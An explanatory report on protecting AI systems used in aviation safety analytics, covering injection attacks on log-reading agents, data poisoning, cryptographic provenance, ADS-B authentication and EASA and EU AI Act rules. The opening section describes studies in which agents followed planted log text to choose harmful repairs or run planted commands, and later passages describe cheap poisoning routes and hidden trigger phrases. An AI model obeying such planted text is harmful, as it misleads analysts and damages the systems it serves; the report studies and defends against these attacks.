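A language model receives both its instructions and the material it analyses as text. If somebody writes an instruction into the material, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Safety reports could carry such instructions, and language models are already used to read some of them. According to *The record is part of the task* (2026), they classify aviation incident reports and maintenance text.

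Most of the research closest to safety analytics concerns AI agents that diagnose computer faults. These agents read logs, the records that software keeps of errors and other events, and suggest a repair or carry it out. Outsiders can influence the logs because software often records what a user typed. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) gives usernames, web addresses and email headers as examples of text that an attacker can choose and the defender stores.

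In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues planted false explanations of faults, each paired with a harmful repair, in the logs of three test applications. Agents based on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, both older models, chose the harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials. The researchers also tried standard injection commands in one of the setups, and every attempt failed. The false explanations apparently worked because they looked like evidence about the fault. Some agents added genuine details, such as the software version, which made the false diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer.

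*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents built on eight models. The agents ran a planted command in 0% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 86% with Llama 3.3 70B, the lowest and highest rates. Llama's rate may partly reflect a general tendency to run dangerous commands, because it also did so in 44% of trials with harmless logs. When Shah told the agents to report their findings without fixing anything, Llama's rate fell to 30% and every other model's rate was below 2%.

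That instruction would offer less protection in safety analytics. Shah measured whether the agents ran commands, but an agent that runs none can still report a false cause, and analysts may act on it. In tests with the small model GPT-4o mini, *Poisoning the Watchtower* found summaries substantially more vulnerable to planted text than classifications. A model that picks from a fixed list of event codes can make fewer kinds of error than one that writes freely, although it can still pick the wrong code.

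In Shah's tests, Microsoft's filter for planted instructions caught one of 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, though both recognised the texts when they appeared outside the logs. Pasquini and colleagues had more success with software that removes user-supplied text from the log before the agent reads it. This blocked the attacks in their tests without making the agents noticeably worse at diagnosing faults, because user text rarely helps to explain a fault.

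Removing the user's text would not work for incident reports, because the pilot's own account is usually the most important part. Shah also recommends giving the agent read-only access and requiring a person to approve any change, both of which are easier to adopt. A model can summarise reports without permission to edit or delete them.

False reports can also mislead an agent even when they contain no instructions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an attacker repeatedly reports that secure software has failed and that a malicious alternative works. An agent that relies on these reports recommends the malicious software. One proposed check is whether a single source supplies an unusually large share of the records, such as 90% of the reported failures.

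Somebody has to check whether confidential incident reports came from different people before the names are removed. Once NASA has removed identifying details and destroyed the original reports, an outside analyst cannot tell whether twenty complaints about one runway came from twenty pilots or one.

### Has this happened to a safety database?

None of these studies documents such an attack on an operational safety database, in aviation or elsewhere. Gyevnár and colleagues say their scenario has not yet been observed, and the other experiments also used test systems or simulations. The closest real incident that Shah cites involved Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. An attacker planted instructions in its software extension for the AI to delete stored data and shut down cloud servers.

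The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since the agents in the main experiment missed most of the forgeries they downloaded. But an attacker would need a reason to falsify safety data and a way to get the false data to analysts. Closed programmes such as ASIAS and Data4Safety take recordings from member airlines, so a stranger cannot simply upload a forged flight. Public copies of datasets, ADS-B logs from volunteers' receivers, and reporting systems that accept unverified accounts are easier targets.

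## Government guidance on keeping AI data intact

*AI Data Security* (May 2025) is the main government guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary and not specific to aviation. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), the aviation industry's guidance at that time offered no protection against data poisoning.

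### Six stages and three risks

The agencies divide the life of an AI system into six stages and name the data risks at each. The middle column gives examples from safety analytics.

| Stage | Example | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Choosing which records to collect | Supply chain |
| Collect and process data | Downloading flight recordings | Supply chain, malicious changes |
| Build and use the model | Training on past approaches | Supply chain, malicious changes |
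| Verify and validate | Testing on other flights | Supply chain, malicious changes |
| Deploy and use | Flagging unusual flights | Supply chain, malicious changes, drift |
| Operate and monitor | Watching for errors and changes | Supply chain, malicious changes, drift |

User feedback that goes back into a model, as EASA plans for its report-processing tools, needs the same protection as the original training data.

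The supply-chain risk comes from data that somebody else collected. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses. If the owner of an address lets it expire, a stranger can buy it and put different content there. The NSA reports that an attacker can often buy enough addresses to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. Another method exploits Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker who makes false edits just before the copying starts could get them into the copies before editors remove them, affecting as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

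The agencies' category of maliciously modified data includes poisoning but also honest faults such as duplicates and missing descriptions of the data. One of their remedies is to add so much clean data that the model "forgets" a small number of false examples. That may work against false records that shift an average, but it is doubtful against a hidden trigger phrase, because extra clean examples did little to stop that attack in Souly and colleagues' tests.

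Data drift is a gradual change that makes the data a model receives less like its training data, for example because an airline buys new aircraft. The agencies suggest using speed to tell drift from an attack, because slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. Speed is a poor guide for safety data. One of the agencies' own examples of drift is a switch from miles to kilometres, which would make every recorded distance 61% larger overnight. An attacker can also make changes slowly, and the managers at Dallas kept errors out of the statistics for years without any sudden change.

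The agencies don't seem to have revised NSA (2025), as its Australian web edition still gives 23 May 2025 as its last update. Several companion documents have followed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published advice on AI supply chains in October 2025, which agencies from eight countries now back. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the March 2026 changes, including new sections on quarantining data and testing models. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers industrial equipment. In May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents.

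### One weather reading on its way to the database

Suppose an airport weather station measures 16.9°C at 18:30. The station's computer sends the reading to the weather service's database, and an airline later copies it into an archive for training models.

The first control is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from data of any length. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits. Changing a reading from 16.9 to 16.8 would change about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different record with the same hash. The station sends the hash with the reading, and the database recalculates it. If a transmission fault has turned 16.9 into 19.6, the two hashes don't match. But an attacker who changes the reading on the way can calculate a new hash and send that too.

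A digital signature prevents this. The station's computer uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to calculate a signature from the hash. The database checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. A certificate from a trusted authority confirms that the public key belongs to this station. The signed record has to include the time, or an attacker could send yesterday's genuine reading again. NSA also wants anyone who later revises the data, such as an engineer correcting a reading, to sign the revision.

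The database then adds the reading to an append-only provenance record, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones. One way to build it is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash of entry n. If an administrator alters or deletes the 18:30 reading a year later, its hash no longer fits the next entry. The administrator could hide this by recalculating every later hash, unless the weather service regularly gives the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator. The agencies acknowledge that organisations sometimes need to delete old data, but don't explain how to do this in an append-only record. One solution is to delete the text of an entry and keep its hash.

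Access control limits who can change the data. NIST (2026), a draft outline from the US standards agency, suggests giving each training pipeline and monitoring program its own identity, with access only to the datasets it needs. For example, the airline's training software could be allowed to read the weather archive but not write to it. These limits would not have stopped the Dallas managers, because their job included classifying the events.

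The agencies also advise buyers to ask for a formal certification that the supplier's data contains no known compromised material. A weather service can honestly certify data containing a false reading that it has not discovered, but with the certification, the airline still knows who is responsible and whom to ask when something looks wrong.

The last control is anomaly detection before training, in which software compares the values with expected ones and flags any that are unusual. The table shows which controls would reveal each of five changes to the reading.

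| Change | Hash sent with the reading | Station's signature | Append-only record | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A transmission fault alters it | Yes | Yes | No | If the change is large |
| An attacker alters it on the way and replaces the hash | No | Yes | No | If the change is large |
| An administrator alters it in the database and replaces the hash | No | Yes | Yes | If the change is large |
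| An administrator deletes it | No | No | Yes | If the gap is noticeable |
| Somebody warms the thermometer | No | No | No | If the change is large |

### Valid signatures on false values

A valid signature proves that the reading came from the holder of the station's key and hasn't been altered since, but not that the temperature was right. A station with a heated thermometer still puts a valid signature on a false reading, and an aircraft with a spoofed satellite receiver would do the same. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that hashes and signatures likewise can't reveal changes made to a dataset before it was published.

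Signatures still help in such cases because they narrow the search. If a suspicious reading has a valid signature and the provenance record is intact, investigators can concentrate on the sensor, its surroundings and the station's computer. Without a signature, they would also have to consider the network, the database and everyone with access to either.

Somebody has to compare a value with another measurement to find out whether it is true. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors or their own senses.

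### Authentication for ADS-B messages

ADS-B messages have no signature. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) notes that anyone with a cheap software-controlled radio can broadcast false ones, so an aircraft that does not exist could appear in the logs. An ordinary signature would not fit, because the whole message has 112 bits and even a compact signature takes 512.

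Ngamboé, Niu and colleagues proposed a way around this in *CABBA* (2023). Moskowitz, Fernandez and colleagues have since developed it into a detailed draft, *ADS-B Authentication* (2026), which is still in progress.

The aircraft's transmitter starts with a secret number and hashes it repeatedly to produce a chain of keys. It uses the keys in reverse order, so hashing any key gives the one used before it, but nobody can work out the next one. For five seconds, the transmitter uses one key to calculate a 28-bit code for each message, which covers about 31 messages. Then it reveals the key. Receivers hash the key to confirm that it belongs to the chain, recalculate the codes and accept the messages that match. A forger who guesses a code has about a one in 268 million chance of being right. The aircraft occasionally signs a key, which links the chain to a certificate for that aircraft.

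Once a key is public, anyone can use it to calculate valid codes, so receivers have to reject messages that arrive after the key. Somebody could also add forged messages with valid codes to a safety archive later. To prevent that, the ground station would have to check each message on arrival and sign its own log.

A technique called phase overlay fits the extra data into the same transmission by varying the phase of the radio wave. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, this does not affect the original signal, so older receivers can still read it. In Ngamboé and colleagues' laboratory tests, two commercial receivers read the ordinary messages correctly, which is encouraging, but two models are a small sample of the equipment in use. The error rate for the new messages was acceptable only when the signal was fairly strong, so distant aircraft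 may be harder to authenticate.

Older equipment is the main obstacle. Moskowitz and colleagues think many modern transponders would need only a software update, but in older ones, particularly on small private aircraft, the hardware probably fixes how messages are encoded. Ngamboé and colleagues expect authorities to need at least five to ten years to agree on a standard and make it mandatory, and aircraft stay in service for decades. Until nearly all aircraft have the new equipment, receivers can't reject messages that lack a code, so a forger can imitate an old transponder.

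Future quantum computers may be able to break today's compact signatures. NSA recommends quantum-resistant signatures for datasets, but Moskowitz and colleagues found that all the ones NIST has approved are too big for the ADS-B channel. A signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the approved standards, takes 19,360 bits. The overlay has room for about 196 bits per message, so one signature would fill 99 messages, or about 16 seconds of an aircraft's transmissions.

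### Authentication for satellite signals

Authenticated ADS-B would expose invented aircraft but not a real aircraft whose satellite receiver has accepted a false signal. Detecting the false signal requires authenticating the satellite signals themselves. Galileo, the European satellite system, is introducing a service that lets receivers check whether a navigation message came from one of its satellites. In *Long term actions*, ICAO expects aviation standards for this service to apply in 2028, and standards for a related system that broadcasts corrections to satellite positions in 2029. Aircraft will also need new receivers. ICAO expects the first receivers that combine several satellite systems and frequencies to enter service between 2032 and 2035, and says a future generation could support Galileo's authentication.

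Authentication would make it much harder to forge satellite messages, such as false orbits that may disturb a receiver for hours. But a spoofer can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them slightly late, which distorts the timing the receiver relies on. A delay of one millionth of a second adds about 300 metres to the apparent distance from a satellite. Authentication doesn't stop jamming either. Analysts will therefore still need to compare positions with radar or pressure altitude in the 2030s.

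### Quarantine and rollback

The Australian centre recommends keeping outside data on isolated computers, scanning it automatically for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and moving it to internal systems only after it passes. The NSA advises organisations not to store suspicious data at all. Quarantine is the better choice for safety data because a suspicious record may be genuine. But quarantine takes time, and a pilot about to land can't wait a day for a weather reading. An airline could use the reading at once, with the usual quick checks, and quarantine only the copy for training.

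Some false data will get through and be discovered later. Suppose a weather service discovers in June that one station has reported false temperatures since 1 April. An airline that kept full provenance records can look up which datasets include those readings, which models it trained on them, and which risk estimates came from the data or the models. It might find that the false readings affected 3 of its 40 models and 12 of its 500 risk estimates. Without such records, it would have to check every model and estimate.

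The airline can then withdraw the 12 estimates and go back to the last pre-April versions of the three models. The Australian centre recommends a registry of tested and approved model versions, which would make those earlier versions easy to find. Analysts then mark the false readings, retrain the models without them and recalculate the estimates. If the new results are practically the same, the error did little harm. If a route's estimated risk has doubled, the airline needs to tell everyone who relied on the old figure.

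NSA tells organisations to stop training and audit a database if its certificate fails a check, but false readings with valid signatures would pass that check. NSA gives no procedure for handling such readings, and doesn't say what to do about past risk estimates or models already in use.

Going back to an older model discards whatever the newer one learned from good data since April, which might include a new hazard. Sometimes no clean version exists. The Army helicopters' altimeters near Washington, for example, probably read low in older recordings too. In such cases, analysts have to estimate the error and correct the data.

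### Costs and evidence

NSA says how little an attack can cost but gives no figures for what its controls cost or how well they work. Hashing takes little computing power, since an ordinary computer can process hundreds of megabytes a second. Signatures are practical for a weather station too, since even ML-DSA signatures would add only about 3.5 megabytes a day at one reading a minute. The larger expense is probably managing the keys, which includes storing them securely, replacing them and cancelling stolen ones. Moskowitz and colleagues note that few ADS-B transmitters have the secure hardware that would be best for this.

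Cryptographers have studied hashes and signatures for decades, so there is good reason to trust them if organisations use them correctly. The evidence for anomaly detection is much weaker. How well detection works depends on the data and the attack. In the weather experiments, the detector that caught the most altered inputs also raised many false alarms. NSA recommends anomaly detection without naming a method, threshold or acceptable rate of false alarms, and it calls the filtering of web-scale training data "a best-effort endeavor".

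The NSA and the Australian centre also suggest training several models and comparing their results. The Australian centre warns that this takes more resources and may not be practical where the risk is low. The comparison works only if the models are trained on different data, because models trained on the same false records may agree on the wrong answer.

The Australian centre says that attackers are already poisoning AI training data and cites research in which several organisations reported being victims, but it doesn't name them. So an airline can't tell from the guidance how likely an attack is or which control to buy first.

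NIST is working on more specific instructions. Its January outline covers software that predicts equipment failures from sensor data, which is close to what airlines do. The possible controls it lists include provenance and input checks. NIST planned to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and the final series in 2027. But on 20 October, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed the January outline as the latest document.

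## European aviation requirements for machine-learning data

Under the NSA's guidance, each organisation decides how accurate or complete its data must be. European aviation regulators are working on more specific requirements. The most detailed set in general use is EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The paper is not binding, but companies can use it to prepare for an approval, and EASA is basing its future rules on it.

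### Learning assurance, step by step

Engineers normally check aircraft software against written requirements. This works less well for a model trained on past flights, because much of its behaviour comes from the data. EASA therefore extends the checks to the data and training, and calls this learning assurance. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the model will perform well on new flights.

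If an airline wants a model that predicts unstable approaches, its developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the model is supposed to work. They might list 40 airports, two aircraft types, and ranges of wind and visibility. One range can depend on another, so the domain might include 30 knots of wind along the runway but only 20 across it.

The developers use this domain to derive data quality requirements, such as airspeed readings accurate to within two knots. They then collect data, label each approach as stable or unstable, clean the values and divide the flights into training, validation and test sets. They use these sets, respectively, to train the model, choose its settings and measure how well the finished model works. They check the data at every stage and keep records that would let someone else repeat each operation.

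The table lists the main requirements that affect data collection, with an example of each for the approach model.

| Requirement | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Values are close to the truth | Altitude agrees with radio altitude over water |
| Completeness | The data covers the whole domain | Every airport has approaches in every kind of weather |
| Representativeness | The mix resembles real operations | A tenth of the data comes from an airport with a tenth of the flights |
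| Traceability | Developers can follow a value back to its source | Each headwind value leads back to two recorded speeds |
| Integrity | Nobody has lost or altered data since collection | Hashes and signatures match |
| Independence | The test set is separate from the training data | No flight appears in both |

### What the data checks can miss

EASA tells developers to look for errors from sensors, sampling, labelling and cleaning, and from relying on a single source, which can leave systematic errors undetected. For example, more recordings from the same Army helicopter fleet would not have revealed that its altimeters read low.

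An inlier is a wrong value that falls inside the operational design domain. EASA's example is a Fahrenheit temperature recorded as Celsius. A true 41°F (5°C) becomes 41°C, a normal summer temperature at some airports. A reading of 178 feet from a helicopter at 278 feet is also an inlier.

EASA uses the word "novelty" for data that seems to belong in the domain only because the developers left out a parameter. Which bad data developers can recognise therefore depends on how they define the domain. For example, if they specified wind, visibility and aircraft type but forgot satellite interference, a spoofed flight would count as normal. It would fall outside the domain if they added interference as a parameter and excluded affected flights.

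EASA normally expects developers to trace data to its origin. For data from outside sources, it lets them start at a later stage if they explain how the source handled the data before then. This is practical, since an airline can't inspect every volunteer's ADS-B receiver. But the provider may have deleted implausible positions before the detailed record begins.

Cleaning data can also hide problems. EASA lists filling in the average as one option for handling a missing value. If a recorder tends to lose data in turbulence, this would make some of the roughest approaches look ordinary. EASA wants developers to confirm that the data still meets its requirements after every change, but that catches the problem only if one of the requirements covers rare approaches.

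The test set must not share any data points with the training or validation sets. Two readings taken a second apart on the same flight are different data points but nearly identical, so dividing the data by flight is safer. Even then, a systematic error can go undetected. If every altimeter reads 100 feet low, the training and test data contain the same error, and the model still scores well.

### An empty cell in a large dataset

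EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells and counting the records in each as one way to check completeness. The table shows these counts for an invented archive of 120,000 approaches.

| | Ordinary weather | Heavy rain | Sharp wind change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport A | 78,400 | 4,900 | 700 | 84,000 |
| Airport B | 29,300 | 1,500 | 200 | 31,000 |
| Airport C | 4,920 | 80 | 0 | 5,000 |
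| Total | 112,620 | 6,480 | 900 | 120,000 |

The archive has no approach to Airport C with a sharp wind change, even though it has at least 5,000 approaches at every airport and 900 in the rarest weather. If C is beside a volcano, as Tenerife South is, this could be the most dangerous combination in the table. A test set drawn from the same archive would also lack such approaches, so a high test score would not measure performance on them.

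At the other two airports, 900 of 115,000 approaches (0.8%) met a sharp wind change. At that rate, C's 5,000 approaches would have included about 39, so chance alone does not explain why there were none. The developers have to find out whether sharp wind changes are much rarer at C, flights divert when they occur, or a cleaning step deleted the recordings. If one in 2,500 approaches at C met a sharp wind change, there would still be a 14% chance of seeing none in 5,000, so the lack of recorded cases does not prove that the danger is absent.

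The developers could look for more recordings, add simulated approaches or remove sharp wind changes at C from the model's domain. The last option takes the least work, but the airline would then have no prediction for those conditions, when it may need one most.

Counting cells is practical only when there are few parameters. Ten parameters with five ranges each produce almost 9.8 million cells, and 120,000 approaches could fill at most 1.2% of them. EASA also mentions principal component analysis, which compresses many parameters into two or three so that people can look for gaps on a plot. But the compression can hide a gap, much as the totals in the table do.

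Representativeness needs a different test, which compares the archive with current operations. Suppose the airline's next 1,200 approaches are 780 to A, 300 to B and 120 to C. If the mix had stayed the same, the expected numbers would be 840, 310 and 50. The chi-square test, one of several that EASA lists, adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

(780 − 840)²/840 + (300 − 310)²/310 + (120 − 50)²/50 ≈ 103

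With three airports, chance alone would produce a value above 6 only about one time in 20. The archive therefore no longer represents the airline's flights. This test can't detect wrong values and would give the same result if every recorded altitude were 100 feet too low.

Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If the developers add 5,000 simulated approaches with sharp wind changes, the share of such approaches rises from 0.75% to 4.7%. The model gets more examples to learn from, but it may overestimate how often these wind changes happen. The developers would have to correct for this, for example by giving the simulated flights less weight when they estimate risk.

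### How much data is enough?

EASA also wants developers to put a limit on how much worse a model could perform on new flights than on its training data. One formula from statistical learning theory gives such a limit:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of independent examples, d measures how complex the type of model is, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With 120,000 approaches and δ = 0.05, a simple type of model with d = 100 has a limit of about 8 percentage points. If d is 10,000, the limit is about 51 points, which is useless in practice. EASA acknowledges that the limits for neural networks are often too loose unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

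The formula also assumes that future flights come from the same mix as the archive, so it gives no assurance about the empty cell at Airport C. False records weaken it too, because if somebody has changed the labels on unstable approaches, the formula limits only the errors measured against those false labels.

### MLEAP's tests on aviation data

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways to meet its objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out with EU funding. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes three examples:

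- **Air traffic control speech.** Software transcribes controllers' instructions, including those spoken with French and Chinese accents. The target was a word error rate of 10%.
- **Aircraft inspection.** Software looks for dents and lightning damage in images, with a target accuracy of 95%.
- **Drone collision avoidance.** A model reproduces the large tables that a system called ACAS Xu uses to keep a drone away from other aircraft.

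The researchers tried methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones similar to the aviation examples, and finally on the aviation data. EASA's concept paper describes several methods from the project. One measures the complexity of samples to find complicated parts of the domain that may have too few examples. Another compares individual samples in the training and test sets to check whether the sets have similar characteristics.

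The methods gave useful results for tables and images but not for speech, which the researchers had converted into lists of numbers called embeddings. The project also identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, such as how developers define the domain, but no method could isolate even a few of them. Most of the methods were not designed to measure these two properties, and all needed experts to interpret the results. The MLEAP Consortium concluded that no single method was enough.

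ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case for completeness because its tables list the inputs the model has to handle. Nobody has such a list for airline approaches. Incident reports may be harder still, since software often converts their text into embeddings too. MLEAP did not test incident reports, so its poor results with speech are only a reason for caution about them.

### Protection against poisoning

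EASA expects developers to identify how somebody could poison their data, choose protections and verify that these work. It suggests checking a model with a technique called STRIP before the model enters service. STRIP, first developed for images, mixes an input with various ordinary ones. A clean model's predictions should vary between mixtures, but a poisoned model tends to make the same prediction each time if the input contains a hidden trigger.

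This could expose a trigger phrase or pattern. It would not reveal false records that have raised an airline's alarm limit from 14 to 18.9 knots, because they do not rely on a trigger. EASA acknowledges that no protection has proved effective in every case, and that defences for machine learning may go out of date faster than those for other aviation technology. It therefore wants systems to fail safely when they face a new kind of attack.

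### The proposed rules and the joint standard

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07. According to EASA, they contain detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls the proposal the first comprehensive attempt at a framework for AI across all aviation sectors. The consultation lasted three months. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring the general framework into the regulations for each field.

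The rules were still a proposal in September 2026, when EASA (2026) described its work to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. Its list of recent work omitted the second proposal but included a draft third edition of the concept paper, on which EASA (2026) had invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds other AI techniques and covers systems that operate with little or no human supervision.

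A joint industry standard is also late. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and the US-based SAE International have worked together on AI since 2019. Their standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) set a mid-September 2025 deadline for comments on a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation, gave a publication target of June 2026. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Three supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027.

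Developers also lack practical instructions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for matters such as the operational design domain, but that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods to use. MLEAP's results suggest this is partly because researchers have not yet found a general method for completeness and representativeness.

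### The EU AI Act

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, sets similar data requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must document where the data came from and how they prepared it, and look for gaps in it. They must also take account of the place and setting where people will use the system, which is a good reason to make a table like the one for the three airports.

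Developers must also examine possible biases. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* links this duty to EASA's objectives and quotes the part of Article 10 about outputs that influence future inputs. A model that helps to classify incident reports creates a feedback loop of this kind if developers later retrain it on its own suggestions.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires suitable measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model fail, like the altered weather data in the GenCast attack.

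These articles do not apply directly to AI safety components in aircraft. Under Article 108, the European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes airworthiness, air traffic management and drone rules for such components. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards those rules.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set start dates of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. EASA's timetable matters more for AI in aircraft, because the duties will come through aviation rules.

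### Does an airline's risk model have to comply?

An airline's back-office model may rank routes by risk or pick out flights for experts to review without controlling an aircraft. In principle, EASA's concept paper covers safety-related machine learning in every field the agency regulates, but its detailed examples come from aircraft, air traffic management and maintenance. Under safety management, it lists quality control of the European incident database, automatic capture of report data and automatic risk classification, but it defers the details of all three to a future version.

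Parts of the paper also fit office software poorly. Many objectives vary in strictness with an assurance level, which reflects how serious a failure would be. EASA will not yet accept machine learning at the most critical levels, and it limits models that learn without labels to the least critical one. The algorithm that sorted the Tenerife headwinds into groups learned without labels, but such a research tool usually has no assurance level.

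EASA's 2024 paper also rules out models that keep updating themselves during use. Powel said EASA's own report-processing tools would be continuously retrained on user feedback. This can be consistent with the paper if staff retrain each version separately and test it before release.

The September paper gives the clearest guidance. In it, EASA argues that approved organisations may not need to qualify an AI tool (formally show that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If they rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

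This distinction is sensible, but an airline could easily misapply it. Suppose a model searches 10,000 flights and sends 50 to experts, who verify them, but nobody checks the other 9,950. If the airline treats the unchecked flights as safe because the model did not select them, it is relying on unverified output. Under EASA's test, the tool should then need qualification, unless another method independently examines all the flights.

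Examining a random sample of the unselected flights can provide partial verification. If experts find no dangerous flights in a sample of 300, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unselected flights are dangerous, though that could still mean almost 100 dangerous flights.

As of late 2026, no binding EASA rule applies learning assurance to such a model. That may change, because EASA's plan for its AI rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, includes amending the Air Operations regulation, which requires airlines to monitor flight data from large aeroplanes. Article 108 of the AI Act does not cover air operations, so the changes would probably come with those for other fields, such as airports.

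Since 2026, Regulation 2023/203 has required airlines to manage information security risks that could affect aviation safety. EASA lists data poisoning during development among the risks that organisations using AI will have to manage under the new security rules. An airline whose risk model influences safety decisions therefore has good reason to protect its training data now, even though no AI rule yet specifies how complete that data must be.

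The AI Act could also apply because it classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk in any industry. A model that ranks routes would probably not count as high-risk, but one that scores individual pilots might, and Articles 10 and 15 would then apply directly. In 2026, the Commission consulted on guidance with examples of high-risk systems, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026). Using the data to score individual pilots would also break the condition on which pilots agreed to flight data monitoring.

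### The American approach

The FAA has so far relied more on existing aviation rules. In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety, it proposes starting with lower-risk uses and gaining experience before moving to more critical ones. Like EASA, it distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that continue to learn.

European and American approaches may become more similar through the joint standard, which its developers presented at an FAA meeting in August 2025. But American researchers face the same difficulties as Europeans. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reviews current methods for checking machine learning and describes uncertainty about how to certify it with confidence. As its title indicates, the paper concerns systems on aircraft, so it would not settle how an airline should check a back-office model.

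### Costs and reasons

Learning assurance could be expensive for an airline. If an expert took one minute to label each of the 120,000 approaches in the example, the work would take 2,000 hours, or more than a year for one person. EASA says that preparing the data takes a very significant part of the effort. Experts also have to interpret the tests for completeness and representativeness. While the standard remains a draft, a company can't be sure which evidence a regulator will accept. Small airlines would be affected most because they would spread similar costs over fewer flights.

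EASA says that AI must not lower safety expectations, but that the assurance effort should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. Bailey reports that the proposed rules also allow controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. This is a reasonable compromise for back-office models if regulators apply it consistently. A coverage table and a regular review of randomly chosen flights cost little compared with full learning assurance, and an airline can start both before the rules are final.
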